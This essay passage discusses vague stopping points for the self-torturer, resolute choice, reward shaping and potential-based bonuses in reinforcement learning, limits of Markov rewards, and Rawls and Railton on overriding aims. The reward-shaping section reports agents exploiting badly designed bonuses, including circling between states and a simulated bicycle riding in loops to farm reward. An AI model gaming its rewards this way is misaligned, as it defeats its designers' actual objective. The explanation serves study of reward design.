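Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), thinks the self-torturer faces the same problem. Some step on the dial is not worth taking, but it is vague which. He begins with a version that has exact numbers. Each payment is worth 5 units, and the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. Compared with where he started, the man's position is then:

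| Setting | Units gained or lost since the start |
|---|---|
| 9 | +32.9 |
| 10 | +33.5 |
| 11 | +32.7 |
| 15 | +2.9 |
| 16 | −16.3 |

He should stop at 10. At 15 he is still slightly better off than when he began, so if he waited until he regretted starting, he would go six settings too far.

Real preferences are less exact, so Elson replaces the best setting with a zone. If the man stops inside it, he may have found the best setting, but either there is no definite fact about whether he has, or he can't know it. If he stops outside it, he could definitely have done better. Elson therefore advises picking a setting in the zone. Elson sets aside whether the steps are imperceptible, but admits that if they were, it would be hard to justify ever refusing $10,000.

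Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, replies that the puzzle is not a sorites. As a heap loses grains, we have less and less reason to call it a heap, other than that we called it one a grain earlier. But the self-torturer has a separate reason to advance at every setting of the dial, because he will get more money without noticing any more pain.

Elson denies that every step leaves the self-torturer better off, though it may seem that way to him. The tallies give Elson some support, since they show that a step can harm the man in a way he doesn't notice. Asgeirsson's reply is more convincing when applied to someone who knows about these harms, has thought about them carefully, and still prefers the money at every setting. No ranking fits that person's preferences, and Elson would have to tell him that one of his preferences is wrong without being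 able to say which.

Elson's practical advice is much the same as Tenenbaum and Raffman's. Both would have the self-torturer advance some way and stop somewhere in a region with blurred edges, so he can decide what to do without first settling whether a ranking exists.

### A stopping point chosen in advance

Quinn's own solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. Asgeirsson explains that Quinn was rejecting the view that a rational person should "see every moment as a possible new beginning", free to change any plan whenever a different one would serve his preferences better. Quinn nevertheless thought that goodness follows a consistent order, so advancing cannot always be better for the man, even if he always prefers it.

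The man could choose his stopping point by comparing only settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 100 and 200. Suppose he likes 100 best. If he had compared 50, 150 and 250 instead, he might have chosen 150. His plan to stop at 100 doesn't depend on 100 being better than 150, or even better than 99. The plan settles only where he will stop, whereas a global objective would have to rank all 1,001 settings and everything else he might do.

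The philosopher Michael Bratman made this feature of plans central to his theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do, so they settle some questions early and leave the details for later. A woman who has decided to visit Boston next month can look for a hotel without reconsidering whether to go, and turn down invitations that conflict with the trip. She doesn't need to have ranked Boston against every other place she could visit.

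A man who foresees his choices but can't keep to a plan may do badly. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings if they are fewer than 200 apart, and the lower if they are 200 or more apart. He reasons backwards from the top of the dial. From anywhere between 801 and 999 he would go on to 1,000, but at 800 he would stop, because 1,000 is too much worse. From anywhere between 601 and 799 he would go on to 800, so at 600 he would stop. By the same reasoning he would stop at 400, 200 and 0, which means that he never starts. Yet he would rather be at setting 100 with $1 million than at 0 with nothing. (If the dial went up to 1,100, he would stop at 100, although the first hundred settings would be no different.)

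If he can keep to a plan, he goes to 100 and stops. Edward McClennen calls this *resolute choice* in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argues it is rational because resolute people do better by their own preferences than people who decide afresh at every point.

### Stopping when one would rather go on

When the man reaches 100, he prefers 101. If he keeps to his plan, he gives up $10,000 to avoid an increase in pain he can't feel, which looks irrational too. McClennen's argument shows that the man does better by being resolute, but a critic can say that he would do better still by being resolute up to 100 and then taking one more step.

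As Tenenbaum and Raffman report it, Bratman's answer is that the man should keep to his plan if he can reasonably expect to regret abandoning it and not to regret keeping it. Bratman thinks he can expect this, because if he abandons the plan he will probably "follow the slippery slope all the way down". Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person should expect that of himself. If he planned to stop at 25 and stops at 26, he has more money and the pain is still acceptable, so it is hard to see what he has done wrong.

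They are right about someone who does stop at 26, since one extra step does him no harm. But if he went on from 25 because the next setting would pay more and feel the same, he has the same reason to go on from 26, and acting on it every time would take him to 1,000, the top of the dial. To avoid that, he must decline to act on it at some setting, and the plan specifies which one.

In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants for the sake of argument that advancing would satisfy the man's preferences better at each step, but argues that it is sometimes not what he ought to do. In *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou also accepts that circular preferences can be reasonable. She points out that people sort options into categories, such as good or terrible, as well as comparing them in pairs. Even if the man prefers each setting to the one before, it would be irrational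 for him to end up with a terrible outcome when he could have had a good one. As with vague projects, this means he must stop in time, but it doesn't settle exactly where.

Keeping to a plan is easiest to defend when the person has learned nothing new since making it. If doctors discover in week 60 that the current damages nerves, the man has a reason to stop early that he didn't have when he made his plan. But he has no new reason to go past setting 100, because he already knew when he chose it that 101 would pay more and feel the same.

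He could also choose well in the first place, because he could try setting 1,000 and then have the dial turned back. A smoker deciding how many cigarettes to allow himself can't experience lung cancer and then undo it, so he has to rely on what happened to other people.

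## Turning one long-term objective into step-by-step rewards

Each step on the self-torturer's dial paid him $10,000, but the steps together harmed him. An agent's builder can choose the reward for each step. If she sets the rewards well, an agent that considers only its next step may still do what is best in the long run, without having to resist its local wants.

Researchers in *reinforcement learning* work on this problem. Their programs learn by trial and error from *rewards*, which are numbers that follow each act. The global objective is the total of all future rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a constant *discount factor*, γ, usually a little below 1. (Whether a trained network comes to pursue the rewards that engineers used to train it is a separate question.)

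### Rewards and values

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent is at A. It can stay there for a reward of 0.5, or move to B for no reward. From B it can go to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task.

An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward never leaves A, because 0.5 is more than 0. Its total is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + ... = 5. Going to the goal would give it a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

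The *value* of a situation is the largest total future reward obtainable from it, and a *value function* gives the value of every situation. Here B has a value of 10 and A has a value of 9. An agent that knows these values can judge an act by adding its immediate reward to 0.9 times the value of the place it leads to:

move to B: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

stay for one more turn: 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6.

So it moves. It has looked only one step ahead, but the value of B already takes account of everything that can follow.

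Bellman's equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, applies this comparison to every situation s:

V(s) = the largest, over all available acts, of R + γV(s′).

R is the immediate reward for an act, and s′ is the situation it leads to. If chance affects the result, the right side is an average. The equation defines values in terms of other values, but an agent with a map can solve it by applying it repeatedly, starting with a value of 0 everywhere. The first pass gives 0.5 for A and 10 for B. The second pass gives 9 for A, the larger of 0.95 and 9, and later passes change nothing.

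The result is a local want that takes later rewards into account. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) compares the slope of a value function with the pull an attractive prospect exerts on an animal. In the row of seven heights, the value of each place would reflect the 7 at the far end, so an agent comparing values would walk down from the 3 if reaching the 7 were worth the trip.

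The discount factor is part of the objective, and changing it can change which action is best. With γ at 0.95, staying at A forever is worth 10 and going to the goal is worth 9.5. The more patient agent should never leave A, because after discounting, 0.5 on every turn adds up to more than a single reward of 10 at the goal.

### Learning the values without a map

An agent without a map can estimate values from experience. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate for each act in each situation. After an act, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for any act in the new situation. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, note that these estimates are certain to approach the true values if the agent keeps trying every act in every situation, the rewards are bounded and the corrections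 are a suitable size.

In practice, it is important that the agent keep trying every act. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the agent happens to stay at A on its first turn. Its estimate for staying rises above 0, while its estimate for moving remains 0. If it always picks the act with the higher estimate, it will never discover the goal. Players of the Harvard game had a similar difficulty with the better key. The usual remedy is to have the agent sometimes choose at random.

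An agent choosing at random can take a very long time to reach a distant goal. OpenAI Five, a program that played a video game, trained on about 180 years of play every day. To speed up learning, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had earlier used "shaping" for training animals in stages, comparing the process to a sculptor working clay.

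### A bonus that makes circling pay

Suppose a designer wants the agent to leave A sooner, so she gives it a bonus of 3 each time it moves from A to B, and the agent can go back from B to A without a penalty.

Going straight to the goal is now worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. But an agent that keeps moving between A and B collects a bonus of 3 every other turn. Each bonus is worth 0.81 times the one before, so the total is 3 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. The agent therefore does best under the new rewards by moving between A and B forever, which earns nothing under the original objective.

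A bonus of 2 would have been safe, because circling would be worth about 10.5 and going to the goal 11. The largest safe bonus is about 2.1. The designer can work this out only because she knows every reward and route, and with that knowledge she probably wouldn't need a bonus.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known case of this problem. The program had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalized for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, because it collected rewards during the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and was not penalized for the rest.

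The program had learned a good way to collect the rewards it was getting, and it had not become short-sighted. Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the whole task, and later programs ride much better. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes simulated bicycles that follow slaloms, lane changes and full circles at 2 to 7 metres a second. These bicycles circle because the path requires it. They were trained with a curriculum, a series of tasks that became harder in stages. Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues published a journal version in 2026.

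### Bonuses that cancel

A year after the bicycle experiment, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that never changes which course of action is best. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), which they call its *potential*. Moving from s to s′ then earns a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The bonus depends on the difference between two heights, so the agent loses by going down what it gained by going up. In the example, let Φ be 0 at A and at the goal, and 3.33 at B. Moving from A to B still earns a bonus of 0.9 × 3.33 = 3, but going back now carries a penalty of 3.33. One lap therefore earns 3 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 0. Going from B to the goal earns 10 − 3.33 = 6.67, so the whole trip from A is worth 3 + 0.9 × 6.67 = 9, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

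To see why this always works, suppose the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The bonuses, with their discounts, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to every later potential, so after n steps all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent reaches the goal, where Φ is 0, the first term disappears. If it wanders for ever, γⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the term disappears anyway. Either way, the bonuses come to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Adding the same amount to every course of action can't change their order. (The loop test for trades in tea and coffee depends on the same idea.)

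Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse course look best in some environment. Such a change can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the plain bonus of 2 was in the example. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes that leave the best courses the same in a given task.

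The potential can also do more than speed up learning. Suppose the designer sets Φ equal to the true values, 9 at A, 10 at B and 0 at the goal. These are the rewards that the agent receives under each scheme:

| Move | Original | Plain bonus of 3 | Φ(B) = 3.33 | Φ = true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| A to B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 | −3.33 | −1.9 |
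| B to goal | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 0 |

In the last column, every correct move has a reward of 0, and every mistake has a penalty equal to what the agent loses by making it. An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward now goes straight to the goal. So the global objective can become a set of local wants that the agent can safely follow without planning ahead.

However, the designer has to know the true values to write down these rewards, and learning those values was the hard part. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, suggests approximating them. Ng and colleagues did this for an agent crossing a square grid, where each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the number of moves the agent would need by dividing its distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative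 of that estimate as the potential.

A poor guess does limited harm. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with these bonuses learns in the same way as one that has no bonuses but starts with Φ as its estimate of the values. The bonuses therefore act like an initial belief about which places are promising, and experience can correct that belief if it is false. The plain bonus of 3 changed the agent's goal, so more experience would only have made it better at circling.

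Engineers often use bonuses that lack this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, studies of potential-based bonuses reported faster learning but mostly used grids and other simple systems, while most successes in robotics came from plain bonuses. One reason may be that people rarely express advice as a potential. It is easier to tell a program "go right or down" than to give every square a number.

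Behboudian and colleagues, including Anna Harutyunyan, examined a method she had proposed for turning any such advice into a potential during learning. They found that it could still change the best course of action, and that once they corrected it, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their replacement leaves the rewards unchanged and biases the agent's choices towards the advice, gradually reducing the bias to zero, so bad advice wastes some time but doesn't affect what the agent finally learns to do.

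### Objectives that step-by-step rewards can't express

So far the objective has itself been a total of rewards. Other objectives may not fit that form. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of some reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this idea for rewards that depend only on the present situation and act. (Such rewards are called "Markov" after the mathematician Andrey Markov.)

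They found simple objectives that no such reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when the agent's situation is only its position. Going north everywhere is acceptable, and so is going east everywhere, but mixing the two is not.

The reason is easier to see with two rooms. Suppose an agent visits one room and then the other, and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its designer wants it to press different colours and doesn't mind which comes first. Let the first room pay a for red and b for blue, and let the second pay c for red and d for blue, after any discount. The four courses are then worth:

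- red then blue: a + d
- blue then red: b + c
- red both times: a + c
- blue both times: b + d

The values of the two acceptable courses add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable courses can't both be worth more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

The agent needs to remember which colour it pressed in the first room. If its situation in the second room includes that colour, a reward of 1 for changing colour is enough. This remedy works for many objectives that depend on the past. Ng and colleagues had already used it for an agent that had to collect numbered flags in order. They included the flags it had collected so far in its situation.

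Abel and colleagues also describe objectives about what the agent would do in a place it can never reach. No reward can distinguish two agents that differ only in what they would do there, because their actual behavior is identical. This limit seems less troubling, since a reward in that place could distinguish them if they had any chance of reaching it.

Abel and colleagues tested how common these failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial environments, usually with four situations and three acts. In nearly every kind of environment they tried, some sets were impossible to express with rewards, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable behaviours became more varied. They also gave an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward for an objective of this kind or shows that none exists, but it requires a full description of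 the environment. An objective may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both, so a designer who doesn't know which environment her agent will be in may have no suitable reward to give it.

### The conditions for a conversion

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the problem from the other side, by working out exactly which objectives a step-by-step reward can express. They treat an objective as a set of preferences among histories, or among gambles that have histories as their outcomes. The first four conditions come from the economics of risk:

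1. For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Its preferences don't go round in a circle.
3. If it prefers one gamble to another, it still does when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same third gamble.
4. If it ranks three gambles, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when the agent can score every history and ranks gambles by their average score. The designer can always convert such a score into step-by-step rewards by setting the reward for each step to the amount by which it raised the score of the history so far. These rewards add up to the final score, but calculating them may require remembering the entire history.

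To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Take any two futures and put the same first step in front of both. This must multiply the difference between their scores by a factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step. With all five conditions, and only then, there are rewards r and discount factors γ such that

score of (step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × score of future.

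The two-button example violates the fifth condition because pressing red in the first room makes blue the better choice in the second, and pressing blue makes red better. The woman who discounted rewards hyperbolically violates it too, because adding the same delay to both rewards reverses her preference. So the condition that allows a simple reward also rules out the preference reversals that Strotz studied.

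Other objectives violate the earlier conditions. Bowling and colleagues consider a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its owner wants the most profit per trip, as long as the taxi averages no more than five minutes late. Route 1 earns $10 and arrives five minutes late. Route 2 earns $14 but arrives ten minutes late, so the owner prefers route 1. Now suppose the taxi must use a third route, which earns $6 and arrives on time, for half of its trips. If it uses route 2 for the rest, it earns $10 and arrives five minutes late on average, which is within her limit. With route 1 it would average only $8, so she now prefers route 2.

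Trips that use neither route have reversed her preference between the two, which breaks the third condition. She could instead charge the taxi a fixed amount for each minute it is late. That would be a step-by-step reward but a different objective, because a high enough fare could make up for any delay.

A dislike of risk can also make an objective hard to turn into step-by-step rewards. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 but varies. An agent that dislikes variation enough will choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. To do this, it has to remember the first number, and Bowling and colleagues point out that adding that number to its situation solves the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a reward can express objectives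 that involve several aims or an attitude to risk.

People often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from how she behaves while pursuing them, so irrational behaviour doesn't show that her goals are irrational. That reply is fair for someone who ranks her options consistently but sometimes fails to act on her ranking. It doesn't help with the selector who can't rank two candidates, or with the self-torturer, whose preferences form a cycle even after careful thought. A designer could give either of them a reward function only by first changing what they want.

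### Different rewards for agents with limited foresight

Even when a reward expresses the designer's objective perfectly, it may not be the best reward to give her agent. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg developed this idea in several papers between 2009 and 2011. *Strong Mitigation*, by Jeshua Bratman, Singh and colleagues, separates the reward that evaluates an agent's behaviour from the reward that guides it. One reward can serve both purposes if the agent has unlimited time, memory and foresight. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, explains that when the agent is limited, the designer can achieve her own goals better by giving it different ones.

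For example, if the agent at A looks only one move ahead and gets the designer's own rewards, it stays at A and earns 5. If it gets the rewards altered using Φ(B) = 3.33, it goes to the goal and earns 9, counted in the designer's rewards, even though it is still looking only one move ahead, because the altered rewards make up for its lack of foresight.

Another method, long used in chess programs, is to search a few moves ahead and then add an estimate of how good the final position is. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) compared this with changing the rewards and found that, for many kinds of agent, any such estimate has an equivalent reward, but some rewards have no equivalent estimate. The first result follows from the sum of bonuses above. An agent that plans n moves ahead with potential-based bonuses adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) to each plan, which is an estimate of the position where the plan ends. The other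 term in the sum is the same for every plan. The second result is plausible because an estimate of the final position ignores the route, whereas rewards can steer an agent away from places where it tends to go wrong. Sorg and colleagues found that such rewards helped when agents had limitations besides a short horizon.

The designer still has to find a good reward. She can try several and keep whichever makes the agent do best by her own standard, but each trial takes time. Sorg and colleagues' earlier method applies hill-climbing to the reward itself. While the agent is working, the method changes the reward, and therefore what the agent wants, in small steps that improve the agent's results by the designer's objective.

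The best reward also depends on how limited the agent is. The plain bonus of 3 for moving from A to B sent the far-sighted agent round in circles, but it works very well for an agent that looks only one or two moves ahead and plans afresh after each move. This agent goes to B for the bonus, and from there the 10 at the goal is the best reward it can foresee.

An agent that looks three moves ahead never reaches the goal. At B, going straight to the goal is worth 10. Going back to A, returning to B for another bonus and then going to the goal is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.8. The agent therefore goes back to A, planning to go to the goal after it returns to B. But when it reaches B again, the two options have the same values as before, so it goes back to A again.

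## Living by one overriding aim

A designer can make up for an agent's lack of foresight by changing its rewards. Nobody sets a person's wants this way, but a person can try something similar on himself by adopting one aim and treating everything else he wants as a means to it.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) calls such an aim a *dominant end*. It takes absolute precedence over every other aim. The person must choose whichever course of action serves it better, however small the difference, so his other aims can only break ties.

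Rawls understands the appeal of a single dominant end. Suppose a woman planning a holiday can visit Rome or Paris but not both. When she asks herself why she wants to go to each, she may find that she really wants to study certain styles of art, which she can do better in Paris. But she may instead find that she wants to see the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum, and has no further reason for either. Then she simply has to choose. Someone with a dominant end never faces this problem, because every choice is a question about the means to that end, which he can answer unless he lacks information or miscalculates. He would have a method that he could follow himself, that covered every choice, and that was sure to find the best option if he had good information.

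### Loyola's balance

Rawls's main example is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who held that our purpose is to serve God and so save our souls. For Loyola, this is the only reason to prefer health to sickness, riches to poverty, or a long life to a short one. He thought we should otherwise be indifferent to these things, like evenly balanced scales, and ready to choose whichever most glorifies God.

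A life with one overriding aim need not be grim. Thomas Aquinas, who also believed in one last end, allowed play and amusement because they rest the mind for more important things. A follower of Loyola might therefore dine with his friends as often as anyone else does. He would act differently only if he learned that the dinners took time from his service to God without helping it, because he would then have no reason to go.

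Rawls's objection depends on how definite the end is. A vague end doesn't remove hard choices. God's intentions are not always clear from revelation or reason, so a believer who must choose between nursing his father and preaching abroad has to weigh the two much as an unbeliever would. If the end is definite, such as political power or wealth, Rawls thinks it fanatical and inhuman never to moderate it for the sake of anything else. He admits that this breaks no principle of rational choice, but says it "still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad".

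Making pleasure the one overriding aim seems as unbalanced as caring only about money. Pleasure can enter into a calculation only if it is a particular quality of feeling with an intensity and a duration, so a hedonist would care about nothing except that feeling. Pleasure may still seem to avoid both problems, because it sounds definite enough to measure and people find it in so many activities that a hedonist need not be fanatical about any of them. Rawls thinks Sidgwick settled on pleasure largely because it promised a clear way to compare everything else.

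Hard comparisons also recur under a single aim. Aristotle's good man prefers a year of noble life to many humdrum years, and Petrarch said that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain. Neither could have found these exchange rates by examining pleasure more closely. Socrates' art of measurement would need such rates too.

The charge that it is mad to subordinate everything to one end relies on the reader's judgement, which a convinced follower of Loyola won't share. It is still a strong objection to giving one end absolute precedence. A man whose dominant end was wealth would have to miss his daughter's wedding to earn an extra five dollars, and few people who say they care most about money would do that.

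But the objection doesn't apply to someone who puts several goods on one scale. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) suggests a list that includes happiness, knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty. Each good gets a weight, and the best act adds the most to the weighted total in the long run. This is a global objective without a dominant end, and the wedding can easily outweigh the five dollars. Rawls's remaining complaint would be that this objective provides no method for finding the weights.

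### A plan that orders many ends

Rawls's alternative is a *plan of life*, which arranges many ends instead of ranking one above the rest. He gives some simple principles for choosing between plans. A person should use the most effective means to her ends. She should prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and something more. If two plans have roughly the same aims, she should prefer the one that is more likely to achieve some of them and no less likely to achieve the others.

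These principles usually leave several plans, none better than the others. The rational plan is the one among these that she would choose after careful thought if she knew all the relevant facts. To choose among them, she can only judge how much she wants each thing.

A plan of life, like the plans Michael Bratman described, leaves the details for later. A person making such a plan tries to drop desires that interfere with her other ends and encourage those that support them. When she chooses a profession, she is partly choosing what to want later, because the work will give her new interests.

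A plan of life replaces some local wants and leaves many others alone. Whether it amounts to a global objective is less clear. Rawls's principles rank only some pairs of plans, and he warns against assuming that each person has a single best life. But he also assumes that a person can compare any two plans and that her preferences aren't circular. If so, she has a complete ranking, and she differs from the hedonist because her ranking comes from her own judgement, not from measuring one quantity.

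That is a large assumption, because the self-torturer's preferences are circular and the selector with two candidates could not compare them. Rawls also assumes that a person who has settled on a plan can resist temptations to abandon it. A plan of life doesn't cure the reversals that Strotz described, because only someone already free of them can carry it out.

### Judging a choice and making one

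For Rawls, living by a plan does not require constant calculation. His theory is meant to supply a criterion of a person's good, and he says a happy life is not one spent deciding what to do. With great luck, someone might even live well by acting entirely on spontaneous inclination.

His reply relies on the difference between a *standard*, which determines which choices are good, and a *procedure*, which is a way of making them. Applying a standard directly can be a bad procedure for meeting it. For example, the standard for a good night is how well one sleeps, but checking every few minutes whether one has fallen asleep is a bad way to sleep.

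People who constantly aim at their own pleasure tend to get less of it, which Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism. A man who values his friends only for the enjoyment they give him will probably enjoy them less than a man who simply likes them. Railton points out that this is a practical problem rather than a contradiction. A hedonist can keep happiness as his standard but stop thinking about it when he acts, which makes him what Railton calls a *sophisticated hedonist*.

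A competitive tennis player learns from a coach that his obsession with winning is spoiling his game. He works at becoming absorbed in the play, comes to enjoy it for its own sake, and wins more. He has not deceived himself, because he knows why he changed and would have changed back if his game had got worse. A sophisticated hedonist treats friendship in the same way. He acts for his friends' sake, but he would live differently if another way of life would make him happier.

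Railton then extends the idea to *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. A *sophisticated consequentialist* is committed to living in the way that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. He trains himself to help at once in an emergency, even though he will sometimes make a mistake that a moment's thought would have prevented. A timid employee who deserves a raise may do better to ask without deliberating if he knows deliberating will make him lose his nerve. Anyone who tried to work out how long to spend on each decision would also first have to decide how long to spend working that out.

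Railton allows that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly give up some happiness for other things. If so, a sophisticated hedonist has reason to stop believing in hedonism altogether. His life might then be better by the hedonist standard, but he would no longer use that standard to notice when his life was going wrong. He would also have nobody to watch the results and change his aims again, as a designer can when she gives her agent a different objective from her own.

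### Affection on a condition

A person who keeps the overriding aim in the background may still be at odds with his own motives. The philosopher Michael Stocker argued in 1976 that modern ethical theories tend to separate our reasons from our motives. He imagined a hospital patient who thanks a visitor for coming and learns that he came only out of duty. Bernard Williams considered a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that if the man saves her both because she is his wife and because morality permits a husband to do this, he has had "one thought too many".

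Railton takes this seriously. He describes a model husband, John, who explains his devotion to his wife, Anne, by saying that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone else. Anne might well be hurt, because John's reason for looking after her has so little to do with her.

Railton contrasts him with Juan, who says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her means a lot to him. Juan adds that the world is better when couples can have a relationship like theirs, but only after a friend asks about needier people. He acts from affection, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

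Railton denies that this condition makes Juan's love less real. Nobody could be unconditionally committed to both a spouse and a child, since the two commitments might conflict. He thinks the condition should apply to Juan's character as a whole, not to each act. Suppose Juan and Linda work in different cities and she is feeling low. The fare for an extra visit would pay for a well in a drought-stricken village, and Juan knows that this would do more good, but he goes to see her anyway. Railton says the visit was the wrong act. But Juan would have stayed at home only if he were less devoted to Linda, and if he were, he might become more cynical and do less good over his lifetime.

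*The Alienation Objection*, a page from an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes a different reply to Stocker and Williams, in which caring directly about particular people can be part of caring about the general good. John would then not need to hide his larger aim from himself. He would only need to understand it as made up of concern for Anne and for every other person.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton's solution fails because the problem concerns more than motives. Kinds of relationship differ partly in the conditions under which a person would end them. A man who would drop a friend as soon as the friendship stopped serving the general good is a doubtful friend, even if he never thinks about doing so.

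Railton has a good answer to Stocker and Williams, because Juan doesn't need a theory in mind when he visits Linda. Cocking and Oakley's objection is harder for him to answer. Most people would leave a spouse who turned out to be cruel, and that willingness doesn't harm their marriages, but being willing to leave in order to do slightly more good elsewhere is different. Railton can suppose that Juan's attachment is so strong that only a much better outcome elsewhere would end it. But the stronger the attachment, the less often the overriding aim will affect what Juan does.

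### When to stop looking for a house

Even someone who never questions her overriding aim has to divide her time among the parts of her life. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that a person who wants her life as a whole to go as well as possible will often settle for what is good enough in its parts. (He calls the best result in one part of life a "local optimum", which is different from the climber's.)

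Suppose a woman can view one house a week. She scores each house from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. Each viewing takes time from her work and her family that is worth 2 points to her. If the best house so far scores 60, the next has a 40 per cent chance of being better, by 20 points on average. The expected gain is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, so she should keep looking. In general, if her best score so far is b, the expected gain from one more viewing is

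(100 − b)² ÷ 200.

At 80, this equals the 2 points that the viewing costs. She should therefore take the first house that scores 80 or more, although better ones are certainly for sale. If she were so busy that each viewing cost 8 points, she should stop at 60. Here is how she would do on average with different cut-offs, at the original cost of 2 points a viewing:

| She takes the first house scoring at least | Houses viewed | Score of her house | Score minus the cost of looking |
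|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 75 | 4 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 98 | 50 | 99 | −1 |

Insisting on a near-perfect house gets her the best house and the worst result.

A woman who works out the 80 is still optimizing, because her calculation includes the time spent searching. Schmidtz distinguishes this from *satisficing*, which means stopping because an option is good enough, without calculating whether to go on. He thinks satisficing is often more sensible, because people rarely know how good the remaining options are, and finding out also takes time. It would be silly, for example, to research when to stop comparing brands of toothpaste. Any cut-off from 60 to 90 in the table gets her within 5 points of the best result, which supports his view. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he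 wanted in a house and resolved to take the first one with at least 85 per cent of them. He bought the first house he saw, which had 85 per cent.

Satisficing makes sense only when it lets an agent stop searching for better options. If a seller already has offers of $200,000 and $210,000 and prefers the larger, he can't justify taking the smaller by saying that it is satisfactory, because both are. The philosopher Michael Slote had argued that taking the smaller offer could be rational.

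Schmidtz also denies that there is always a best choice for a life as a whole. He borrows an example from John Pollock in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so steadily that waiting one more day is always better. The immortal can rank every day, but no day is best. If he always waits, he will never drink the wine, so he should just pick a date.

A person torn between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs him may have a different problem, because he has no common measure for the two. Schmidtz thinks that he too may just have to pick, since putting off the decision forever would serve neither aim. Happiness can be a standard for judging a life, according to Schmidtz, but it doesn't provide a common measure, because people become happy by pursuing other things they already think worthwhile, and a happy marriage doesn't make up for a ruined career.

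### Steering by a detailed ideal

A person can also pursue an aim without scoring anything. In *On Goal-Models*, an essay online by February 2026, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes thinking of an intelligent agent's goals as *goal-models*. A goal-model is a detailed picture of how the agent wants the world to be, just as a world-model is a picture of how it thinks the world is.

Ngo contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which he calls "global but shallow". A utility function can score almost any state of the world, but usually by a few simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. Goal-models are "local but deep". (By "local" he means close to the goal, so a goal-model is not a local want.) An architect with a great cathedral in mind knows how each part should fit with the rest, so she can tell when an arch is too low and have it rebuilt. But she might have no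 idea how to score someone else's cathedral, or whether to prefer a 60 per cent chance of one building to a 40 per cent chance of another.

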